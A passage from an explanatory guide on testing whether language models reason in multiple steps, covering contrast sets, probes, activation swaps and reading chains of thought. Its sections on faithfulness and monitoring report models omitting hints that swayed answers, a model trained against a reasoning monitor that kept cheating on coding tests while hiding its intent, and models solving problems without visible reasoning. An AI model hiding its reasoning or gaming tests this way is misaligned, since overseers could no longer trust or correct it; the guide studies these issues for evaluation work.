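The table extends the example to other results. We assume that, for a given type of model, results on two tests are independent. Any shortcut model, including one that learned the pattern, has only a 10% chance of passing the "different test".

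| Result | No shortcut model knows the pattern | Half of them know it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 90% | 67% |
| One failure | 10% | 15% |
| Two passes on the same kind of test | 99% | 71% |
| One pass, then one on a different test | 99% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, a failure moves the evaluator further from 50% than a pass does, so Gardner and colleagues are right in that sense. A second test of the same kind adds little, because models that know the pattern will probably pass it too. A different test adds much more because it excludes those models.

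The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real share of shortcut models or how often they pass. The result also depends on the starting belief. An evaluator who began with a 20% belief that the model reasons step by step would end at 33% after one pass, if half the shortcut models had learned the pattern. A real model may also take the steps on some questions and skip them on others. The calculation is still useful because the evaluator has to state which rival explanations a pass would make less likely.

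### What the TeaBReaC scores support

Trivedi and colleagues offered contrast-set results as indirect evidence that training on TeaBReaC, with its artificial texts and rival chains, had taught models to reason in steps. The table shows F1 scores before and after that training. The ordinary questions come from DROP's development set, which researchers use to check a model while building it. Gardner and colleagues wrote the contrast set by hand.

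| Model | Ordinary questions | Contrast set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 76.1 → 81.4 | 53.4 → 60.1 | 22.7 → 21.3 |
| BART-Large | 72.3 → 81.3 | 53.7 → 61.8 | 18.6 → 19.5 |
| T5-3B | 82.0 → 86.7 | 61.8 → 66.8 | 20.2 → 19.9 |

If the training had mainly replaced shortcuts with reasoning in steps, scores should have risen much more on the contrast set than on ordinary questions, because shortcuts help on ordinary questions but often fail on edited ones. T5-Large gained 5.3 points on ordinary questions and 6.7 on the contrast set, so the gap shrank by only 1.4 points. For BART-Large, the gap widened by 0.9 points. It narrowed by 0.3 to 4.1 points for three other models, which had already received extra training in arithmetic.

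Such small changes are hard to interpret. BART-Large's gap narrows by 0.7 points if we use DROP's test set for the ordinary score, and widens by 3.0 points if we use the development set but count exact matches. If the paired scores vary about as much as in the earlier comparison of Models A and B, a gain on the contrast set's 947 items has a margin of error of nearly three points. The gain of 6.7 points is well outside that margin, but a one-point change in the gap is within it.

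The gap in points may even make the training look more effective than it was. T5-Large started 23.9 points short of a perfect score on ordinary questions, and training closed 22% of that shortfall, compared with 14% on the contrast set. For BART-Large, the figures are 32% and 17%.

Without any TeaBReaC training, T5-3B, a larger version of T5-Large, scored 5.9 points higher than T5-Large on ordinary questions and 8.4 points higher on the contrast set. Using the larger model therefore narrowed the gap between the two scores by 2.5 points, more than TeaBReaC training did for T5-Large. The larger model may have been better at reasoning in steps, but a gain of this kind doesn't require special training against shortcuts.

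The scores do support the more modest conclusion that the benefit of TeaBReaC wasn't limited to the patterns of DROP, because the models improved on edited questions that other researchers had written by hand. By contrast, when Geva and colleagues trained TASE on generated edits, its score on the same questions barely changed.

These gains don't show that the models stopped skipping steps. A model could have gained as much by getting better at counting, arithmetic or finding dates. Trivedi and colleagues partly addressed this by training T5-Large on only some of the material and testing it on two contrast sets, the handwritten one and the one by Geva and colleagues. Single-step exercises alone added 0.5 to 2.3 points. Multi-step questions added another 2.7 to 3.5, and balancing the patterns of reasoning added a further 1.7 to 2.8. Practice with single operations therefore explains only part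 of the gain. But no version left out the distractor chains, so the experiment can't show whether blocking shortcuts made a difference.

The remaining gap of about 20 points is ambiguous too. It may come from shortcuts, or the edited questions may just be harder.

#### Larger gains on longer questions

The results by number of steps are more encouraging. Without TeaBReaC, T5-Large fell from 79 to 58 F1 as questions required more steps, but with it the score stayed roughly level. The gain was 5 points on average and about 20 on the longest questions, which the paper defines as four or more steps in one place and five or more in another. This favours the explanation that the model learned to connect steps, because such a model should improve most on the questions with the most steps.

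These results could have other causes, though. T5-Large had the most room to improve on long questions, and TeaBReaC gave it far more practice with rare kinds of question. Balancing reduced the share of training examples that followed the ten most common patterns from 70% to 4%. With this practice, a model could learn what rare kinds of question usually ask for and answer them without taking every step.

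A score that stays level as the number of steps rises is also slightly odd for a model that takes every step. At 95% accuracy per step, such a model would answer 90% of two-step questions but only 77% of five-step ones. Either T5-Large made almost no mistakes on the added steps, or it didn't need all of them. These were ordinary DROP questions, on which shortcuts still worked, and another model predicted the step counts. The same breakdown by number of steps on a contrast set would be better evidence.

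### When a capable model fails

A failure isn't conclusive either, because a model that can take both steps may still make a mistake, even when the edit is sound and the new question is no harder.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses such mistakes using a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but the reason may be poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer, as if surprised.

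Removing an unrelated obstacle from a test can also make a failure stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

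Firestone applies the distinction mainly to image recognition. One kind of program had to choose from a fixed list of labels and made seemingly strange mistakes, such as confidently labelling a pattern of stripes and swirls as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Similarly, if a prompt requires a question-answering model to name a city, the model may name one even after the text it needs has been deleted, because the prompt gives it no way to say that the answer is missing.

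An evaluator can check whether a test condition caused a failure by changing one condition at a time, such as the length of the text, the wording or the answer format. If the model then passes, the old condition caused the failure. A missing ability becomes more likely if the model keeps failing, as Nim did, or if its errors follow a systematic pattern, as the parser's did.

An evaluator who keeps making allowances can explain away any failure. Which allowances are fair depends on the claim. If a model fails *Glass Harbor* questions when it answers directly but passes when it can write out its reasoning, it can evidently take the steps under some conditions. But a company that will use only direct answers needs to know about the failure. The evaluator should decide which conditions matter before seeing the results.

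### The lookup-table argument

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, even if it passes every test anyone has devised, because intelligence depends on how the system produces the behaviour. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

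Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It carries on this way and passes the test. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

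A similar table could list every possible *Glass Harbor* text and question next to the right answer. It would return "Tarn" when Ferrand is the director and "The text doesn't say" when Fact 1 is missing. It would pass every contrast set, distractor chain and deletion test without taking either hop at the time of the question, because whoever filled in the table had already taken all the hops.

Block thought a machine or a Martian could be intelligent without thinking as people do, as long as its mental processes weren't of a kind that rules out intelligence, such as looking up answers. An evaluator can likewise accept that a model takes steps in an unfamiliar way.

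#### Could such a table exist?

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block put the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. But size matters to an evaluator, who wants to know how an actual model on actual hardware reached its answers.

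Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that passing can still be statistical proof, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and each word carries roughly 5 bits of information, which makes β = 16.7 bits a second. A conversation of *t* seconds can therefore go in about 2^(β*t*) ways. A machine that can store *N* bits, and needs at least one for each conversation, can last for at most

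*t* = log₂(*N*) / β seconds.

Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. Even with storage far denser than physics probably allows, the limit is about 27 seconds once signals have to travel across the machine. With a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

The same reasoning applies to fresh *Glass Harbor* items. Suppose a program picks two films, two directors and two cities from lists of 1,000 each and puts the four sentences in any order. It can produce about 2.4 × 10^19 different items, or 24 million for every parameter of a model with a trillion parameters. A model that reliably passes a random sample of them can't have memorised the answers.

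But that excludes only one rival explanation. A model could also pass by using the rule "find the title and return the next city", which takes up hardly any space and needs no memory of earlier items. Block anticipated something like this when he suggested a hybrid machine with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". He based the tricks on Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords such as "father". A language model that remembers some answers and finds others through shortcuts would be a similar hybrid. To make that unlikely, the evaluator needs several kinds of fresh test, each defeating different tricks.

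Block also argued that anyone who adds to the definition of intelligence that a system must not rely on an enormous table concedes that behaviour alone is not enough, because this condition concerns how the system works inside. The point is sound, but an evaluator who accepts it can still use what is known about the size of computers alongside the test results.

#### Is the behaviour the ability?

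Another reply to Block is that some abilities can't be faked. Shieber gives the example of someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour. It would be silly to say they were only pretending to be fluent, because being fluent means being able to speak like that.

The dependence claim is similar. A model satisfies it if its answers depend on the evidence for every step, whatever the text and however the model works. The lookup table therefore satisfies it too. The same is true of the combination claim, as far as tests can measure it by how the answer changes with the facts. For these two claims, the main remaining doubt is whether the tested items are representative of the rest. If a model passes all of 300 randomly generated sets, its failure rate on sets of that kind is probably below about 1%. It could still fail much more often on real articles about famous films, where it can use memory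 and other shortcuts.

But Block's argument applies in full to the internal claim. If a model that identifies the director and one that only matches words give the same answer to every version of the text, testing more versions won't distinguish them.

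## Reading the model's written reasoning

An evaluator can't distinguish those two models by testing them on more edited texts, but if a model writes a chain of thought, the evaluator can examine that as well as the answer. Before answering "Lindholm", the model might write "Mara Voss directed *Glass Harbor*. Mara Voss was born in Lindholm."

Writing also changes the task, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written "Mara Voss", it only has to answer the one-step question of where Voss was born. This probably explains much of the gain from written reasoning in *Omanic*. So passing a test with written reasoning doesn't show that the model can take the same steps when it answers directly.

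An evaluator can ask whether the written steps are valid, meaning that they are true, connected and sufficient for the answer. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which the steps produced the answer. A model's reasoning would be valid but unfaithful if it wrote two correct sentences about Voss but picked Lindholm because that is the only city in the text. Another model might confuse the two films, write that Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Harbor*, and answer "Tarn" because of that sentence, which would make its reasoning faithful but invalid.

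Both questions require the raw text. If a provider returns only a summary by another model, the evaluator is grading a paraphrase.

### Grading the steps against a known chain

Validity is fairly easy to check when the benchmark supplies the intended chain. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) automated the check with Freebase, a database that stores facts as links between entities. They told models to write one fact per step, and a program matched each step to the most similar fact in the database. The reasoning passed if the matched facts formed an unbroken path from the question to the right answer.

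On one set of questions, ChatGPT scored 49.9 F1 for its answers but 37.1 for its reasoning. Across six models, the average gap between the two scores was 15.8 points on that set and 16.4 on another. Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning that passes their test "faithful", but the test checks whether the reasoning is valid.

The second gap is less reliable than the first. No model scored above 4.2 for reasoning on the second set with the basic prompt, so the gap is nearly the same as the answer score. Two experts largely agreed with the program on 100 of ChatGPT's responses, but all of these came from the first set. The program may have missed many sound chains of reasoning in the second.

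In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) graded models' reasoning steps by hand. They gave 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from R1. They discarded questions whose text lacked the answer, which left 1,080 responses. Annotators counted the hops in each response, compared the count with the number the question required, and assigned the response to one of seven categories. The table illustrates the categories with the four-sentence *Glass Harbor* text.

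| Hops written | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As many as required | None | Voss directed the film; Voss was born in Lindholm |
| As many as required | At least one is wrong | Ferrand directed the film; Ferrand was born in Tarn |
| Too few | A step is missing | Voss was born in Lindholm |
| Too few | A step is missing and another is wrong | Ferrand was born in Tarn |
| Too many | Irrelevant steps at the end | Both correct steps, then Ferrand's birthplace |
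| Too many | Irrelevant steps earlier on | Ferrand's film, then both correct steps |
| Any number | The question is misread | The model looks for the city where Voss made the film |

Yadav and colleagues count a hop each time the model draws on a new document, so the two facts about Voss would count as two hops only if they were in separate documents. An evaluator with a single short text should count facts instead.

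On 2WikiMultihopQA, most models wrote a fully correct chain of reasoning for about 80% of the questions and got nearly all the answers right. On MuSiQue, the larger models wrote one for only 45% to 65% of the questions, though their answers were still fairly accurate. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap between the accuracy of its answers and that of its reasoning. The smaller Llama-based model's share of fully correct chains fell from 53% on two-hop questions to 16% on three-hop questions and 9% on four-hop questions.

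These gaps don't mean that the models skipped steps, because the most common fault was writing too many hops, and a response with every required step and one detour doesn't count as fully correct. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a response with too few hops and the right answer. An earlier version of the scheme had a separate category for these responses, but the final version groups them with short chains that led to wrong answers, so an evaluator who uses it should also record whether each answer was right. Even then, the model may have taken the missing step without writing it.

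Grading a MuSiQue response by hand took about four minutes. Yadav and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini grade responses by listing the hops and then choosing a category, which was about 20 times faster. It chose the same category as the annotators for 92.6% of one model's responses on 2WikiMultihopQA, but for only 46.6% of another's on MuSiQue. Agreement on MuSiQue was at most 78.3%, so the automatic grader was least reliable on the questions that are hardest to answer by shortcuts.

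### Cutting or corrupting the text

The evaluator can test faithfulness by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. This resembles evidence deletion, except that the evaluator edits the model's reasoning instead of its input.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a large model's answers depend on its written reasoning, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. On three benchmarks, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on the text than smaller ones did.

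For *Glass Harbor*, the evaluator could replace the first written sentence with "Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Harbor*" and let the model continue. If the model answers "Tarn", it has used the written step. An answer of "Lindholm" is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the sentence or checked it against the supplied text and corrected it. Reading the continuation may help the evaluator tell which happened.

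Cutting the text has a similar weakness. If the reasoning is cut off after "Mara Voss directed *Glass Harbor*", the model may still answer "Lindholm" by taking the second hop without writing it. This shows the model didn't need the second sentence, but not that it would have ignored the sentence if it had been there. These tests also require inserting text into the model's reasoning, so they are mostly practical for open models.

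Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots to see whether the extra processing alone helped. It didn't, which suggested that the words mattered. Newer models can behave differently, as in Greenblatt's test of two-step recall, where Gemini 3 Pro did better when meaningless numbers followed the question. With such a model, some of the benefit of long written reasoning may come from computation that the words don't describe.

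### How people read the text

Removing a sentence can also show whether it affected a later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) used this method to test whether people can identify such influences by reading the text.

Researchers collected 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems. For a chosen target sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, they concluded that the model had depended on the removed sentence. They never removed the sentence just before the target, because the model would probably have written the removed sentence again instead of the target. They also switched off random sampling, so that only the removal could change the result.

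Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin without the correct sentence. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Neither taking more time nor having experience with AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the majority was right only about 40% of the time.

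One problem is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to say what it should find first. The wrong options include an earlier sentence that already gives the distance.

The example also shows a limit of the study. The problem itself gives the distance, so the model could still find it without the written repetition. The test therefore measures which sentence affected what the model wrote next, not necessarily which fact the final answer needed. The participants might have done much better at judging whether the arithmetic was valid, but their low scores are still a good reason not to infer influence from reading alone. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen-3's, so how misleading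 a text is may depend on the model.

### Planting a hint

A third way to test faithfulness is to introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". This pattern and others like it lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations reviewed mentioned the pattern.

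Those models wrote their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason before answering. They added six kinds of hint to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

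For the *Glass Harbor* text with both films, the hint could be "A film historian thinks the answer is Tarn." If the answer changes from "Lindholm" to "Tarn", the reasoning should mention the historian. But answers also vary between runs, so the evaluator has to ask the question several times without the hint to see how often the model answers "Tarn" anyway.

If the written reasoning leaves out a hint that changed the answer, it leaves out a cause of that answer. The written steps may still have affected the answer, and the model may be less likely to leave out a hop than a hint. Written reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out something else.

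#### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) turned hint tests and related methods into a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads what the tested model wrote and predicts something about its behaviour. How well the monitor can do this is the tested model's monitorability. The evaluations are of three types:

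- **Intervention:** The evaluator changes something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence in the text of why the behaviour changed.
- **Process:** A problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. Experts list them, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** The evaluator can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it from the text.

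Process evaluations come closest to testing whether a model reasons in several steps, but they depend on the experts' list being complete. That list may have gaps, since HotpotQA's questions contain many shortcuts that its own creators overlooked.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on the evaluations, scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the answers that depended on a hint and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

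OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. A monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on one task, which tested whether models shift their judgements to please the user.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, also helped the monitor. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning before it. So an evaluator who can see only answers would learn less by asking a model how it reached "Lindholm".

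These evaluations show whether the text contains enough information to predict a particular property, but they can't show that every written step contributed to the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so evaluators can run most of the evaluations on their own models. The release also includes a filter that makes intervention tests less sensitive to random changes in the answers.

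### When training changes what the text mentions

Training can change a model's written reasoning without changing the behaviour that the reasoning is supposed to reveal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They penalised it whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but hid its intention. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating.

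Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought during training. Their result means that two models with equally clean reasoning may not be equally reliable, because a model trained on grades for its written steps may have learned to write the steps that graders like. An evaluator who trains a model with a multi-hop grading scheme and then tests it with the same scheme could have the same problem.

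### How much a model can do without writing

Written reasoning is easier to trust if the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. If the model can solve the whole problem without writing out any steps, the text may play no part in producing the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured this ability with mathematics problems for its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It rated each problem by how long a student who does well in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

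*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 blog post, reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model had solved nearly everything in the test suite. The estimate also assumes that the model would have failed every task in a set of much longer tasks. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

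The post reports especially clear gains on tasks that require steps in sequence, including look-ups that chain several entries together, which is what multi-hop questions test.

Better general training seems to drive much of this progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, models should keep getting better at unwritten reasoning as they improve in general.

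A person with the text at hand can answer the *Glass Harbor* question in seconds. A model that can do mathematics that would take a person many minutes, without writing out the steps, probably doesn't need to write "Mara Voss" before answering "Lindholm", although success on one kind of task doesn't guarantee success on another. An evaluator can check by asking the same questions with written reasoning switched off, where the model allows it. If accuracy hardly changes, the model didn't need the written steps for those questions, however sensible they look. Tests that examine the model's activations can then investigate whether it took those steps internally.

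### Tasks that are too long to solve unwritten

The same measurements support reading the text on harder problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to use written reasoning as working memory when a task is difficult enough. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it generates, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before the next token. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

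Training can also encourage text that helps the model. OpenAI points out that when reinforcement learning rewards good final answers, it in effect searches for the chains of thought that most help the model reach them. If only the answers are graded, the model has no direct incentive to make the text look good. But text that helps the model can still be hard for people to interpret, as the study by Levy and colleagues suggests.

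Developers can sometimes choose a model that has to write more. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing power and performed slightly worse, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each size only once, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

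An evaluator can make a multi-hop test longer for the same reason. Suppose a model almost never answers questions that need 30 hops through invented facts unless it can write out its reasoning, in which case it usually succeeds. The text, or at least the extra processing that comes with it, must be helping. To find out which, the evaluator can replace the name at hop 12 with one from another chain of facts and let the model continue. If the later hops continue from the new name and lead to a different answer, the model was using that written step. Some hops may still be missing from the text, because a model that can do five hops at a time without writing only needs to write down every fifth result.

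## Looking for the intermediate steps inside the model

A model that writes down only every fifth result has to work out the other four internally. Behaviour alone can't settle whether it does, but an evaluator who can see inside the model can test this by looking for those results directly. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly through attention, a mechanism that draws on the activations of earlier tokens.

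In the four-sentence *Glass Harbor* example, we should look for the name "Mara Voss" in the activations for the question, which refers to her only as "the director of *Glass Harbor*". If the model takes the first hop there, her name should become readable at the word "Harbor" or soon after it. Finding her name in the activations for Fact 1 wouldn't show that the model had taken this hop, because the text already gives the name. The question has to come after the text because the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones.

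### Probing for "Mara Voss"

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. An evaluator could build one for directors as follows:

1. Write several hundred texts like the *Glass Harbor* one, using the same 20 directors but pairing them with different films and cities.
2. Run the model on each text and question, and save the activations at the last word of the film's title in the question.
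3. For each layer, train a classifier to name the film's director from the saved activations.
4. Test the classifier on new texts about new films.

Each text names two directors, so a probe that detects only which names are in the text will be right half the time. The baseline is therefore 50%, not one in 20.

A high score can also come from the probe's own learning. The activations at "Harbor" identify the film, so if the same films appear in training and testing, a flexible classifier can memorise which director goes with which film. A control task measures how much the probe can learn this way. The evaluator assigns each film an arbitrary director and trains the same kind of probe on these false labels. If this probe scores as well as the one trained on the real labels, the original score provides little evidence about the model.

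Another control keeps the real labels but uses an untrained model with random weights. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, took this approach and reported how far the trained model's score exceeded the untrained one's:

*S* = (*F*(trained) − *F*(untrained)) / (1 − *F*(untrained)),

where *F* is the probe's F1 score as a classifier. If the probe scores 0.8 on the trained model and 0.5 on the untrained one, *S* is 60%.

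The probe read the model's attention rather than its activations. It used how strongly the final token attended to each part of the input to identify which statements the model needed and in what order. The classifier was deliberately very simple, comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, so that the probe would not learn to solve the task itself.

One task was to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, which takes two steps, picking out the *k* smallest and then choosing the largest of those. GPT-2 could do this only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions had probe scores of 77% to 94% for the first step and 88% to 98% for the second, while the original GPT-2 never scored above 26%. The first step was readable from the early layers, but the second became readable only from about layer 10 of 12.

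The results for LLaMA 7B on short logic puzzles were less clear. The probe's score for finding the useful statements fell from 45% with four statements to 9% with 24, yet the model still answered 86% of the longer puzzles correctly. The low score could mean either that the model found the statements in a way that averaged attention doesn't reveal, or that it didn't need them.

A high score can also mislead, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. "Mara Voss" might be readable at "Harbor" just because the name and the title share a sentence, while the model answers by returning the first city mentioned. One check is to ask a question that doesn't depend on the director, such as how many words are in the film's title. If the name is just as readable then, the probe has probably found an association rather than a reasoning step.

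Hou and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information its attention heads track by removing some of those heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing 40% of the heads that focused on position in the list made little difference. So the model needed the heads that tracked size, though removing a head also removes its other functions. They ran this test only on the number task.

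### Replacing Voss with Ferrand

An intervention is a more precise test of use, because it changes the internal state and checks what happens to the answer. For *Glass Harbor*, the steps are:

1. Ask the original question and confirm that the model answers "Lindholm".
2. Ask where the director of *Glass Orchard* was born, and save the activations at "Orchard".
3. Ask the original question again, but at one layer replace the activations at "Harbor" with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there.
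4. Check whether the answer changes to "Tarn".

The evaluator repeats this for other layers and many other texts. If the answer changes to "Tarn", the model used something in the transplanted state, but not necessarily Ferrand's identity. The state might already have contained "Tarn" or the title *Glass Orchard*, which the later layers could look up again.

Taking the activations from a different text distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose that in this donor text, Ferrand directed *Paper Lantern* and was born in Carrow. The original text mentions neither.

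| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Tarn" | The state identified Ferrand, and the later layers found his birthplace in the original text |
| "Carrow" | The state already contained the donor's answer |
| "Lindholm" | The model didn't use this state, or the evaluator chose the wrong layer or token |
| Anything else | The swap probably disrupted the model |

Another useful check is to transplant the model's internal representation of Voss from a text where she directed another film. The answer should still be "Lindholm". If it changes, the swap itself is disrupting the model.

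Zhang and colleagues ran a test like this on the small model they had trained from scratch. They took the activations for a bridge entity from a single fact and put them into a two-step question at layer 5 of 8. Early in training, this usually turned a right answer into a wrong one. Later the answer stayed right more and more often, and the model's accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time. Putting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on the activations there. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way wherever it appeared, which let it use the entity in new combinations.

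In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered a two-step question. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. The researchers then graph which internal features influence which others. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed the model getting from Dallas to Texas, then combining Texas with a feature for "say a capital" to reach Austin.

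Such a graph describes the substitute model, so its links need checking in the real one. The researchers did this by replacing internal values. When they replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". The equivalent test for the Dallas question is to replace the values for Texas with those for another state and see whether the model answers with that state's capital.

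### Hops through remembered facts

The Dallas question and many of the best-known experiments on hidden steps require the model to recall facts. These experiments give some idea of how often a model does both steps internally in such cases.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To look for the first hop, from the song to Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier activations to show which words they favour. They applied it at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", changed the song to "Thriller", and compared how strongly each version favoured "Stevie". At the best layer, the correct song gave the higher score in 71% of such comparisons for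 the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance is 50%.

To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the model's activations towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest. Increasing model size improved the first hop but not the second. Both effects occurred together in at most 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

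These figures count any increase, however small. They show that a two-step route exists but not how often it determines the answer. The results also varied a lot between kinds of question. For 12 of the 52 kinds, the largest model showed both effects more than 64% of the time.

This kind of variation was even greater in the later test by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, which filtered out guesses and direct associations. When GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 7.6% of questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. But its score without written reasoning was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score is low mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country.

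To compare these scores with what happens inside a model, the researchers examined Mistral 7B with a method called Patchscopes. It copies an activation over a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions. The model then continues writing. If the activation comes from the end of "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and the model writes "1984", the activation contained the year. Patchscopes revealed bridge entities more often when they were countries than when they were years, which matches the pattern in the answers.

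They also followed OLMo 7B through its training, because its training data is public. They found 110 two-step questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered only 13 of them correctly at any stage. In 12 of these, it had learned the single facts first, and the starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training data. These few successes are hard to explain by direct association.

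### When the first hop finishes too late

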